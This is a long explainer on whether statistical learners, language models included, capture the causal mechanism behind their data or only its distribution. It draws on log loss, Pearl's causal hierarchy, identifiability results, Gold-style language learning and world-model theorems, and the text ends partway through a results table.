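# Do statistical learners capture the mechanism behind their data, or only its distribution?

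## What is the difference between learning a mechanism and learning a distribution?

A statistical learner is a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the program's predictions match a set of examples. A scoring formula measures how far off the predictions are. Neural networks, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, are statistical learners. They learn from examples, without anyone writing the rules of grammar or arithmetic into them.

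A learner's training examples come from some process, such as a game with fixed rules, an illness spreading through a population, or people writing sentences for their own reasons. A learner that predicts the examples well may have learned that process, or only the frequencies it produced in the data. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have argued over the difference for decades. Language models have intensified the argument because the answer affects whether we can say that these models reason.

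### Mechanisms, distributions and interventions

The mechanism, or data-generating process, determines both the data it produces and the data it would produce if someone changed part of it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) counts a program, an equation, a causal model or a simulator as a mechanism, as long as it has consequences beyond reproducing the sample. The observed distribution consists only of the probabilities with which combinations of values occur in the data as collected.

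In a long record of barometer readings and weather, low readings go with storms, which is a fact about the distribution. The mechanism is that an approaching storm makes the needle fall, and pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't bring rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl also used a barometer in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), to complain that ordinary algebra cannot express this asymmetry.

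Probabilities don't show which quantity causes which. A conditional distribution gives the probabilities of one quantity given the values of others, such as the chance of a storm given a low barometer reading. Bayes' rule converts this into the chance of a low reading given a storm, and both describe the same record equally well. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, therefore moves from probabilities to a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable's value arises from its causes and some noise. The equations are assignments, read from right to left. Cho's example is a book on a desk, whose new position depends on the force of a push and an unknown amount of friction. Pushing harder changes where the book ends up, but moving the book by other means doesn't change the force of the push.

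Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside instead of observing it. In a structural causal model, this means replacing the variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation alone. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y after someone sets x, whereas P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases where x happened to occur. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its sales records may include months with the doubled price, but the price rose in those months for some reason, and customers may have been reacting to that reason.

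### What training by log loss rewards

A function approximator is a formula with many parameters that can be trained to approximate an unknown function using only examples of its inputs and outputs. The simplest learner uses a table instead. Cho describes one with a row for every possible case, filled with observed frequencies. The table assigns probability zero to any case not yet observed, and the number of rows quickly becomes enormous. A neural network replaces the table with a formula whose parameters are shared across all cases, so it also returns an answer for cases outside the sample.

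Language models fit this description. *LLMs as Function Approximators* (Schlangen, 2024) describes such a model, at the technical level, as a function from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a distribution over the next token. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a passage gives a probability for the whole passage. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) instead defines a large language model as a language together with a probability for every finite sequence of words.

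The usual score in training is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is zero if the model assigned the outcome a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2, and two bits for 1/4, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Write p(x) for the true probability of an outcome x and q(x) for the model's. The expected log loss splits into two parts, as *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) shows in three lines:

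−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

Expected log loss equals the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data. Only the divergence depends on the model, q, so training cannot change the entropy. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a particle physics study, therefore calls the entropy the irreducible loss.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The proof uses the fact that the natural logarithm of t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting t = q(x)/p(x), multiplying by p(x) and summing over the outcomes that can occur shows that minus the divergence is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. So log loss has exactly one minimum, the true distribution. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) calls a loss with this property strictly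 proper.

Suppose it rains on 70% of days of a certain kind. A forecaster who always says 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.88 bits a day, all of it entropy. One who always says 0.9 has an average loss of 1.10 bits, and the extra 0.22 bits are divergence. One who always says 1 would have an infinite loss on the first dry day.

When a model predicts from a context, such as the words so far, the same identity holds within each context. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) writes the excess loss as the divergence between the true and predicted next-token distributions, averaged over contexts. Each divergence is smallest when the prediction equals the true conditional distribution for that context, so matching the true distribution in every context minimizes the average. But the average weights each context by how often it occurs, so predictions in contexts that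 never occur don't affect the expected loss.

This describes an ideal case, because a real network reaches the minimum only if its formula can express the true conditional distribution, there are enough examples, and the training procedure finds the right parameters. Zenil and colleagues add that "the data" means the data after selection, so if somebody filters or reweights the examples, the minimum moves to the resulting distribution. The identity uses p only as a list of probabilities, so any given model has the same expected loss under two mechanisms that yield the same list.

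### Two mechanisms behind one table

Three bits are enough for an example. The exclusive-or of two bits, written XOR, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

In mechanism 1, two fair coins set a and b, and y = a XOR b. In mechanism 2, two fair coins set b and y, and a = b XOR y. With each outcome written in the order a, b, y, mechanism 1 turns the coin results 00, 01, 10 and 11 into 000, 011, 101 and 110, while mechanism 2 turns them into 000, 101, 110 and 011. Both mechanisms therefore produce the same four outcomes, each with probability 1/4. In every outcome each bit is the XOR of the other two, so we can't tell from the distribution which bit was computed from the others.

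When a learner predicts the bits in the order a, b, y, the entropy is 1 bit for a, 1 bit for b and 0 bits for y, because a and b determine y. If the learner assigns a probability of only 0.9 to the correct y, its loss on y is 0.15 bits per row, all of it divergence. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) makes the general point that an inaccurate predictor can have a high loss even where its input fully determines the target. If a learner receives only a, its best prediction is a probability of 1/2 for each value of y, even though the rule is deterministic.

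Suppose the learner is perfect and gives each of the four rows a probability of exactly 1/4. What does this distribution imply about the effect of setting y to 1 from outside?

| | Mechanism 1 (y = a XOR b) | Mechanism 2 (a = b XOR y) |
|---|---|---|
| Observe that y is 1 | a and b always differ | a and b always differ |
| Set y to 1 | a and b are independent fair coins | a and b always differ |
| Set a to 1 | b and y always differ | b and y are independent fair coins |
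| Set b to 1 | a and y always differ | a and y always differ |

Under mechanism 1, setting y to 1 deletes the equation y = a XOR b. Since a and b are still independent coin flips, all four combinations of them remain equally likely. Under mechanism 2, y is itself a coin flip, so setting it to 1 leaves the equation for a in place. That equation becomes a = b XOR 1, which makes a always the opposite of b. A learner that answered from its conditional distribution would say that a and b always differ, which is correct for mechanism 2 but wrong for mechanism 1. More training data would not help, because both mechanisms produce the same distribution of rows.

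The last row of the table shows that setting b gives the same result under both mechanisms, so an experimenter who could set only that bit could not tell which mechanism produced the data. A mechanism is identifiable from a given kind of data if the data, together with stated assumptions, rule out every other mechanism. These two mechanisms are not identifiable from observation alone, or from observation combined with setting b.

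The tie also occurs outside XOR. Cho builds two models with continuous quantities, one in which the input reaches the output through two intermediate variables and one in which it goes through a single variable. The output has the same conditional distribution given the input in both models. (As printed, the model with two branches counts the input twice; the match holds once each branch carries half of it.) Someone who records only input and output cannot tell which intermediate variables exist or what would happen if one of them broke.

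### Three senses of "it learned the mechanism"

People who say that a network learned the mechanism can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

The weakest claim is fit, meaning that the model's probabilities match the observed distribution. Log loss measures this, and low loss on fresh examples from the same source is evidence of fit. The perfect three-bit learner fits its distribution by construction.

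A stronger claim is that the model is stable under change, meaning that it stays right when the inputs shift or someone sets a variable from outside. Suppose a network predicts y from a and b without error. If mechanism 1 produced its data, the network stays right even if someone rigs the coins or sets a by hand, because y still follows from a and b. If mechanism 2 produced the data, setting a by hand makes y a coin flip independent of a and b, and the same network is right only half the time. The parameters and training loss are identical in the two cases, so stability depends on how the data were produced as well as on the model. Evidence for it has to come from tests under conditions that differ from training.

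*Gears vs Behavior*, a LessWrong essay, describes how economists met this problem with the Phillips curve, which summarised almost a century of data in which high inflation went with low unemployment. Central banks then pursued more inflation, people came to expect it, and the 1970s brought high inflation and high unemployment together. The curve fitted the past data but failed when one part of the system changed its behaviour, as theorists who modelled individual people's expectations had predicted.

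The remaining claim is that the model's internal computation corresponds to the parts of the mechanism. Neither fit nor stability establishes this. For example, one program might store the four answers of the XOR rule in a list, while another calculates a + b − 2ab. They agree on every input, however the bits are set, so we can distinguish them only by looking inside. *Gears vs Behavior* gives the physical example of two gearboxes, one with three gears and one with five, whose wheels turn identically for every turn of the crank. For neural networks, the relevant evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations, and from experiments that alter those activations and record the effect on the output.

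Each kind of evidence bears on one of these three claims and does little to settle the other two. A high test score is no evidence about a model's internal parts, and a successful probe does not show that the model's predictions would stay accurate under an intervention.

People on different sides of this dispute tend to be arguing about different claims. Pearl told Quanta Magazine that all the achievements of deep learning amount to "just curve fitting", though he also said he was very impressed by how much curve fitting could do. His objection concerns stability, since on his account a system that only optimises some property of observed data has no basis for answers about interventions. By 2023 he had softened this view for language models. He said in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023) that text can itself report what interventions do, but he still denied that ChatGPT had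 a causal model of its own. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in their "stochastic parrots" critique that language models string together forms of words by probability, without reference to meaning. Zečević et al., in *Causal Parrots*, combine the two complaints and conjecture that models recite causal facts embedded in their training text. The suspicion is older than either complaint. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that neural networks treat learning as "a sort of statistical modeling". Rothschild (2026) quotes them in *The New Associationism* and replies that such modelling has turned out to be very powerful. Others hold that predicting well enough requires modelling the source. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) offers an unusually clean case, in which every training sequence comes from a newly invented artificial language, so the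 network can lower its loss only by inferring the language from the tokens so far. Even there, two languages that give every sequence of tokens the same probability would produce the same loss, so training would not push the network to tell them apart.

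## Can observed data settle which mechanism produced them?

Ties like the one between the two three-bit mechanisms are the normal case. Whatever process produced a set of observations, some other process could have produced them with the same probabilities but would respond differently to an intervention. The proof starts from a ranking of causal questions.

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Questions of association are about what we can learn about one thing by seeing another. For example, a shop can work out from its sales records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if someone acted, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different, such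 as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions on the two lower levels, intervention and association, but the reverse is generally not true. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised and unsupervised learning on the level of association, and multi-armed bandits, algorithms that learn by trying out actions, on the level of intervention. By this classification, training a language model to predict text is learning by association.

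*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) works through all three levels with an invented drug. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant patients have high blood pressure, and 95% of them do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of the patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of those without it. Resistant patients always survive with the drug and survive 70% of the time without it. Non-resistant patients never survive with the drug and survive 30% of the time without it.

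| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many treated patients survived, and how many untreated ones? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone got the drug, and how many if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of the untreated patients who died, how many would have lived with the drug? | 2% |

The drug looks helpful in the records because doctors mostly gave it to resistant patients, who tend to survive anyway. Giving it to everyone would cut survival from 40% to 25%. A randomised trial would show this, but no trial can directly answer the counterfactual question, because patients who have died can no longer be treated. The answer can be calculated from the full set of equations, which also implies that about 89% of the untreated survivors would have died with the drug, so the doctors in this example chose their patients well.

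### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues say that one level of the causal hierarchy collapses to a lower one when the facts on the lower level determine every fact on the higher. If intervention collapsed to association, any structural causal model that matched the observed probabilities would also correctly predict the effect of every intervention. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that the levels almost never collapse.

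"Almost never" here means that models with a collapse take up zero volume in the space of possible models over a given set of variables, just as a line takes up zero area on a sheet of paper. The space is continuous, and models that agree on all three levels count as one. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space will have a collapse with probability zero. Such models do exist, though. If a coin sets x, and y copies x, then observations and experiments together settle every counterfactual.

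Whatever the true mechanism, observed data alone cannot settle what interventions would do, a point that *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also makes. The argument has two cases. Suppose first that some variable in the true mechanism affects another. A rival mechanism could then have one hidden factor that sets all the variables at once, with the observed probabilities. For the three bits, this would be a four-sided die that picks one of the four rows. The records would look the same, but setting one bit would leave the other two unchanged.

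Suppose half of a group of patients get a treatment, half recover, and the records show no relation between the two. These records could come from a population in which no variable affects any other, or from one in which a quarter of the patients would recover only with the treatment but happen to be patients whom doctors never treat. In Bareinboim and colleagues' version of the second case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

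Experiments can also fail to settle counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. Suppose a perfect trial finds that half of patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment could make no difference to anyone, or half of the patients could survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have survived without treatment in the second.

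The theorem assumes only that there are finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and that no variable affects itself through a loop. Hidden factors may influence several variables at once. Sample size doesn't matter, because the theorem takes the exact probabilities as given, which is more than any finite data set provides. The theorem still allows the data to answer particular causal questions. Bareinboim and colleagues take the theorem to show that causal inference needs assumptions from outside the data, and they warn against reading it as a general impossibility result.

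Real mechanisms may not be random draws from a smooth distribution. Many rules of interest, such as copying or XOR, are exact, and exact rules typically take up zero volume. This objection has some force for counterfactuals, as the copying example shows, but none for the step from observation to intervention, where the gap exists for exact rules too.

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes an unusual case in which all three levels coincide. The system is the language model itself, which turns a prompt into text. Nothing inside that system causes the prompt, so observing a prompt and setting it give the same distribution of outputs. The result covers only questions that condition on the prompt alone. It also concerns how a language model generates text and does not establish what the model has learned about the process behind its training data.

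### Why a more powerful network does not help

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that a collection of neural networks is not guaranteed to recover the structural causal model behind its data, however large the networks are and however much data they are given. This is true even though a structural causal model consists of functions and noise, and a large enough network can approximate any function as closely as we like, a property called universal approximation.

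A neural causal model has one network for each variable. Each network receives the variable's direct causes and random numbers between 0 and 1. Two variables can share a random number, which then acts as a hidden common cause. For every structural causal model, some neural causal model matches it on observations, interventions and counterfactuals. But for almost every structural causal model, another neural causal model matches the observations exactly and gives wrong predictions about interventions. Both have the same log loss on observational data, so training can end at either, even though universal approximation guarantees that the right model is among the candidates.

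A known causal graph can supply the missing reason. The graph shows which variables directly affect which others and which share hidden causes, but not the equations. In the drug example, suppose we know that doctors' decisions depend only on blood pressure and chance. We can then compare treated and untreated patients within each blood-pressure group. Among patients with high blood pressure, 100% of the treated and 70% of the untreated survive. Among the rest, the figures are 1.6% and 30.7%. High blood pressure occurs in 23.75% of the population, and weighting the groups accordingly gives 25% survival if everyone gets the drug and 40% if nobody does. These answers are correct, and they come from only observational data and the graph. The calculation needs both treated and untreated patients in each group.

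If the records left out blood pressure, the same graph would not be enough. Resistance would then influence both treatment and survival, with nothing in the data to separate its effect from the drug's. Xia and colleagues offer a way to test whether an effect is identifiable. They build the networks so that each receives only the inputs that the graph allows, and train two copies on the same data. Both copies must match the observations, but they train one to maximize the predicted effect of the intervention and the other to minimize it. The effect is identifiable if and only if the two predictions agree. They tried this on simulated data from eight causal graphs, four with an identifiable effect and four without, and the results supported the method.

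When a treatment's effect is identifiable, a modeller can compute it by replacing the treatment's network with a constant, even if the learned equations differ from the true ones. If there are no hidden common causes, the effect of every intervention is identifiable once the graph is known. The proofs assume that every combination of values has a positive probability, which strict rules such as XOR violate.

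The problem then becomes finding the graph. Researchers can sometimes recover parts of a graph from observational data by assuming faithfulness, which means two variables are independent only where the graph implies it. The three bits violate this assumption too. In mechanism 1, a helps determine y, yet the two are independent when b comes from a fair coin.

### Equal loss, different extrapolation

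The results so far concern what happens when someone interferes with the source of the data. But even when the source is unchanged, a user can give the model an input that the source would never produce. Contexts that never occur don't affect log loss, so two models can both reach the lowest possible loss and still continue such an input differently.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Two rules define these strings: the numbers of a's and b's match, and an a never follows a b. A prompt such as abaa breaks the ordering rule, so no training string begins that way. The researchers checked whether the network's completions of such prompts still followed the counting rule, with as many b's as a's in the whole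 string.

The network kept to the counting rule in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, against 0% before training. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more kinds of network, adding examples meant to encourage this behaviour in one and discourage it in the other. All three kinds reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they kept to the rule. Log loss therefore cannot explain the 43.7%. The researchers attribute it to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

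The training strings satisfy both rules and don't indicate which one should still hold when a prompt breaks the other, so the remaining 56.3% are not errors in any absolute sense. A person who expects the counting rule to hold is also relying on a bias.

In practice, hardly any text has a probability of exactly zero, and if every string has some probability, only the true distribution reaches the minimum loss. But Reizinger and colleagues show that a model can come arbitrarily close to that minimum and still lack an important property. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from a distribution with this ability and change its predictions only on some long prompts made up of examples. Each such prompt is so rare that the change in loss can be arbitrarily small, yet the ability fails on those prompts.

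### Valid sentences without the grammar

A language model receives sentences that people write but, for the most part, no labelled list of sentences that they never would. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can work out from examples of this kind. He treated a language as a set of strings. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An adversary picks one and shows its strings one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on, even if it cannot tell when it has reached that point. Gold's abstract, as the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reproduces it, calls this kind of presentation a "text". An "informant", by contrast, tells the learner whether a string belongs to the language.

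Gold proved that identification from text is impossible in general, even for some very simple families of languages. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a proof that uses integers in place of sentences, simplified here. The true set is either all integers or all integers from some starting point upwards. An adversary shows the learner 0, 1, 2 and so on. Since the true set may be "from 0 upwards", a successful learner must eventually guess this. When it does, the adversary shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on forever. Every integer eventually appears, so the true set is "all integers", and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. A learner that settled on "all integers" at the start would fail whenever the true set has a starting point.

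An informant removes the difficulty. The learner can go down its list and name the first candidate that agrees with every label so far. Any wrong candidate disagrees with the true language about some string, and the learner will rule it out once the label on that string eventually appears.

Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which families of languages a learner can identify from text. These include every family containing only finite languages, according to *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), but *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) says her criterion excludes the vast majority of families. Some cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue that children, who seem to learn without an informant, must have an innate capacity specific to language. Johnson (2004) points out that people disagree about what the theorem shows.

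Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's setting but require the learner to produce a new string from the language rather than name the language. In the integer example, the learner can always add one to the largest number it has seen. The result belongs to every candidate set that is still possible, so the learner always gives a valid answer without needing to identify the set.

Their theorem extends this to every countable list of infinite languages, provided the learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. The general algorithm tracks the candidates that fit the examples so far and moves to narrower and narrower ones until its output lies inside the true language. For a finite list, a fixed number of examples is enough for valid generation, but no fixed number is enough for identification, even with two candidates. If one candidate contains all strings and the other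 only those of even length, the adversary can delay the first odd-length string arbitrarily long.

Valid output is therefore poor evidence that a learner has found the rule. The theorem shows that a learner can always produce grammatical sentences without having identified the grammar, contrary to a common inference. It does not show that language models work like this algorithm, or how many examples they would need.

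The learner in the integer example sacrifices breadth, since it never names a number below the ones it has already seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a tension between validity and breadth. A generator that is too broad produces invalid strings, which they compare to a language model's hallucinations, while one that is too cautious produces only a small part of the language. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) cites a later proof that, under the most demanding definition of breadth, generating a language is as hard as identifying it. Producing the whole range of valid sentences is therefore much stronger evidence that a learner has identified the language than never producing an invalid one. A model that matched the true distribution exactly would have identified the language as a set, because the valid strings are the ones with non-zero probability, but many different grammars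 could generate that set.

### What interventions and changed conditions add

The direct way to overcome these limits is to intervene. For the three bits, setting y in a few trials is enough to tell the two mechanisms apart, though the experimenter has to assume that setting y changes nothing else.

Sometimes a natural change in conditions can take the place of an experiment. Suppose we have the three-bit table from one place and a second table from somewhere else. In the second table, a is 1 in 90% of the rows, b and y are each 1 in half of them, and each bit is still the XOR of the other two. Mechanism 1 produces this table if the coin that sets a is biased in the second place. Under mechanism 2, the coins for b and y would have to land differently from each other 90% of the time. If we assume that separate coins stay independent everywhere, only mechanism 1 remains. Without that assumption,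 both mechanisms could produce the second table.

Some changes of conditions do not distinguish the mechanisms. If the second place differs only in the coin for b, the two mechanisms again produce identical tables.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, make a related point about machine learning. Suppose a disease causes a symptom, and a classifier has to predict the disease from the symptom in a new hospital where the disease is more common. Adapting the classifier requires knowing which causes which, because the causal direction determines what stays constant between hospitals. The first hospital's records are not enough to determine that direction without further assumptions. Symptom data from the new hospital can help in principle, even if the cases are unlabelled, because a change in how common the disease is also changes how common the symptom is.

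### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt also reverse the question and ask what a system must know if it already copes well with many changes of conditions. In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff in an environment that follows a causal graph. Other people may then alter the environment, for example by fixing a variable, shifting its value or doing so only some of the time, and they tell the agent what they changed. The agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

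They prove that, for almost all such tasks, the decisions of an agent with zero regret under all these alterations determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. If the regret is small but not zero, one can still recover an approximate model, but its errors grow in proportion to the regret and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions under all the alterations.

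The proof works by inferring probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its decision. In a simple case, suppose the agent wins a prize for guessing correctly whether a hidden bit is 1, and the bit is 1 with an unknown probability p above one half. We tell the agent that we'll force the bit to 0 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The bit is now 1 with probability (1 − q)p. A perfect agent switches its guess from 1 to 0 when this falls below one half. If we raise q slowly and see the switch at q = 0.375, then 0.625 times p is one half, so p is 0.8. The proof recovers the rest of the model by combining alterations of different variables in this way.

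This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because it starts from different information. Good decisions under interventions are already facts on the second level, so an agent that makes them must have obtained such facts somehow. Richens and Everitt say explicitly that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. In that case, it can't become robust in their sense either. A network with only observational data and no helpful built-in assumptions will fail under some of the alterations.

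In this theorem, "learned a causal model" means that an outsider could reconstruct the model by querying the agent about many situations. Of the three senses distinguished earlier, this is stability under change. It does not show whether the agent's internal computation has parts that correspond to the mechanism. The theorem also assumes that the agent performs well under a very large set of alterations, covering every relevant variable. It applies only to decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying an image, although Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended to others.

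*General agents contain world models* (2025), a later paper by Richens and others, covers agents that do affect their environment. The agent sees the complete state of the world at each step, and the next state depends only on the current one and the agent's action. Any agent that can reach a wide range of goals with bounded regret, including some that take many steps, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and one can extract the model from how the agent acts when given different goals. The model predicts the results of the agent's own actions, but it need not include what would happen if someone else changed a part of the world that the agent cannot touch.

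*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random. It also requires less of the agent, because the proof needs only goals made up of two alternatives.

Both theorems apply only to systems with broad, measured competence, so neither establishes that any existing system contains such a model. Success on a benchmark drawn from the same source as the training data does not meet this condition.

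### Text that reports experiments

Apart from any later training by verified rewards, language models learn by observing text, but that text also reports the results of interventions, as Pearl came to accept. An example is "We doubled the dose and the fever went down". A model can learn true statements about what interventions do to fevers because somebody may already have found out and written it down. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, since it concerns the variables that the data record, which here are words.

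Zečević et al. accept this point in *Causal Parrots* and build on it to conjecture that language models recite causal facts. They describe a causal model whose variables are facts about the causes in another system. For example, text about altitude and temperature includes the statement that altitude affects temperature, so a language model can learn to give that answer when asked. It has then learned a correlation between causal statements. On their account, it could not answer causal questions that the text doesn't cover. Richens and Everitt report that language models reach the best available accuracy on some benchmarks of causal reasoning, and that researchers still dispute whether genuine causal reasoning produces it. A benchmark cannot settle that dispute if its answers appear in textbooks, because a model could be reciting them.

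Text contains methods as well as facts. People describe how they changed one thing at a time, compared the results and drew a conclusion, and a learner might pick up the method and apply it to something new. Lampinen and colleagues tested this idea in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They trained agents only to imitate records of an expert who first experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used the findings to reach a goal. The agents never chose an action during training, but when they were later allowed to act in new situations, they ran their own experiments and used causal links that had never occurred in the training data. Language models trained only to predict the next word could also generalise such strategies, given a prompt with a few worked examples and explanations.

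This does not contradict the hierarchy theorem either. The agents had passively learned a procedure for intervening, and they learned about the new links by using it. The result requires that the data show somebody experimenting and that the learner be able to experiment when it meets the new case. A chatbot that can only answer questions about a fixed table of observations cannot experiment, but a model that can run code or operate laboratory equipment may well be able to.

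A test that distinguishes reasoning from recitation needs causal questions about a system that no text describes. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Jin and colleagues used variables named with letters. They told the models which variables were correlated, and under what conditions, then asked whether a causal claim followed. The seventeen models they tested scored close to chance. Further training raised the scores, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. That fits the parrot account well, though the models are now several generations old.

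In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen and colleagues let language models experiment. They adapted a test from developmental psychology in which the subject tries objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on. The researchers made up each machine, so no text could contain the answer. The models did well when any one of the right objects was enough to start the machine. They did much worse when it took two objects together, even when the evidence for this was just as strong. Adults show a similar bias.

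The models could not have solved the easier machines by recitation alone. Their failures on the harder ones suggest that they started with a bias about how causes usually combine, perhaps learned from human writing, and that the evidence they were given often did not overcome it.

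## When is an intermediate probability the correct answer, although a strict rule decides the case?

A strict rule gives exactly one answer in every case, but a learner's best forecast may still be an intermediate probability. Here, the correct forecast is the one with the lowest expected log loss that any learner could reach with the same information and computing time. It depends on the rule, but also on which inputs the learner sees, which rules fit its examples, and how long it can compute.

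### A missing input

In the three-bit example, two fair coins set a and b, and y = a XOR b. A learner that sees only a should give y = 1 a probability of 1/2. Its expected loss stays at one bit per row, however many rows it has seen. Giving it the rule wouldn't help, because the rule determines y only when b is also known.

If the coin for b is biased, the correct probability changes but stays intermediate. Suppose b is 1 in 80% of the rows. The correct probability that y is 1 is then 0.8 when a is 0 and 0.2 when a is 1, and the expected loss falls to 0.72 bits. A learner can find these probabilities by counting rows, even if nothing inside it corresponds to b. A mechanism that drew y at random with the same probabilities would produce the same records of a and y.

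In these examples b changes at random from row to row. If one toss fixed b for the whole data set, a single row would reveal it (a = 0 and y = 1, for example, imply that b is 1), and the learner could then predict every later y with certainty. Many sequences fall between these extremes, because a hidden state changes over time and the output partly reveals it. The artificial languages in *Learning to Learn a Language* work this way. Each is a small program that updates between 8 and 32 numbers at every step and outputs one byte, which records only whether each of the first eight numbers lies in the upper or lower half of its range. The best predictor has to infer the probability of each hidden state from the bytes so far.

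Machine learning researchers call uncertainty aleatoric if no further training could remove it, and epistemic if it reflects how little information the training data provide about a particular prediction. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to study language models. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric depends on which inputs the learner sees. The uncertainty about y is aleatoric for a learner that sees only a, but it disappears once b is added to the input.

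### Several rules that fit the data

Now let the learner see both a and b, but suppose that no example so far has had a and b both equal to 1. XOR and OR, which is 1 when at least one of the two bits is 1, both fit these examples because they agree on the pairs 00, 01 and 10. For 11, XOR gives 0 and OR gives 1. If the learner started with equal priors, meaning that it considered both rules equally likely, they are still equally likely after the examples, and the correct forecast for 11 is 1/2. A learner that picked one rule and assigned its answer a probability of 99% would have an expected loss of 3.3 bits on this case instead of 1 bit.

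If labels are always right, one example of the pair 11 with the label 0 shows that the rule is XOR rather than OR. Suppose instead that a random 10% of labels are wrong. XOR would then produce this label with probability 0.9 and OR with probability 0.1, so by Bayes' rule the probability of XOR rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The forecast probability that the next 11 will also have the label 0 is only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because that label may be wrong too. A second such example raises the probability of XOR to 0.988 and the forecast to 0.89. More such examples will make the learner practically certain of XOR, but its forecast can never exceed 0.9.

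The forecast of 0.82 has an entropy of 0.68 bits. Of this, 0.47 bits come from the label noise and would remain even if the learner knew the rule. The other 0.21 bits are epistemic and shrink as the learner sees more examples. This split can't be inferred from the forecast alone, because a learner that was certain of XOR but faced 18% label noise would also forecast 0.82.

With any number of candidate rules, the ideal forecast is an average in which each rule counts in proportion to its probability given the data:

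P(next | data) = Σ P(next | rule) × P(rule | data)

The result depends on the priors. A learner that starts with a 90% prior on XOR should assign 90% probability to 0 for the pair 11, and no example of the other three pairs can change that forecast.

*Learning to Learn a Language* describes a trained network whose ideal forecast is such an average, with the programs that generate its artificial languages as the candidate rules. As a sequence gets longer, the program that produced it gains weight and the forecast sharpens. The programs contain a little random noise that gives every byte some chance of coming next, so even the ideal forecast never reaches 0 or 1.

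After training, the researchers froze the network's 300 million parameters and gave it binary sequences that follow fixed rules. For each loss, the last column of the table shows the constant probability on the correct symbol that would produce it.

| Sequence | Rule | Loss per symbol after a million symbols | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin–Shapiro | Parity of the number of adjacent pairs of 1s in the position's binary form | 0.04 bits | 0.97 |
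| Kolakoski | The sequence lists the lengths of its own runs | 0.13 bits | 0.91 |
| Primes | 1 if the position is a prime number, otherwise 0 | 0.28 bits | 0.82 |
| Pi | The binary digits of pi | 1.00 bits | 0.50 |

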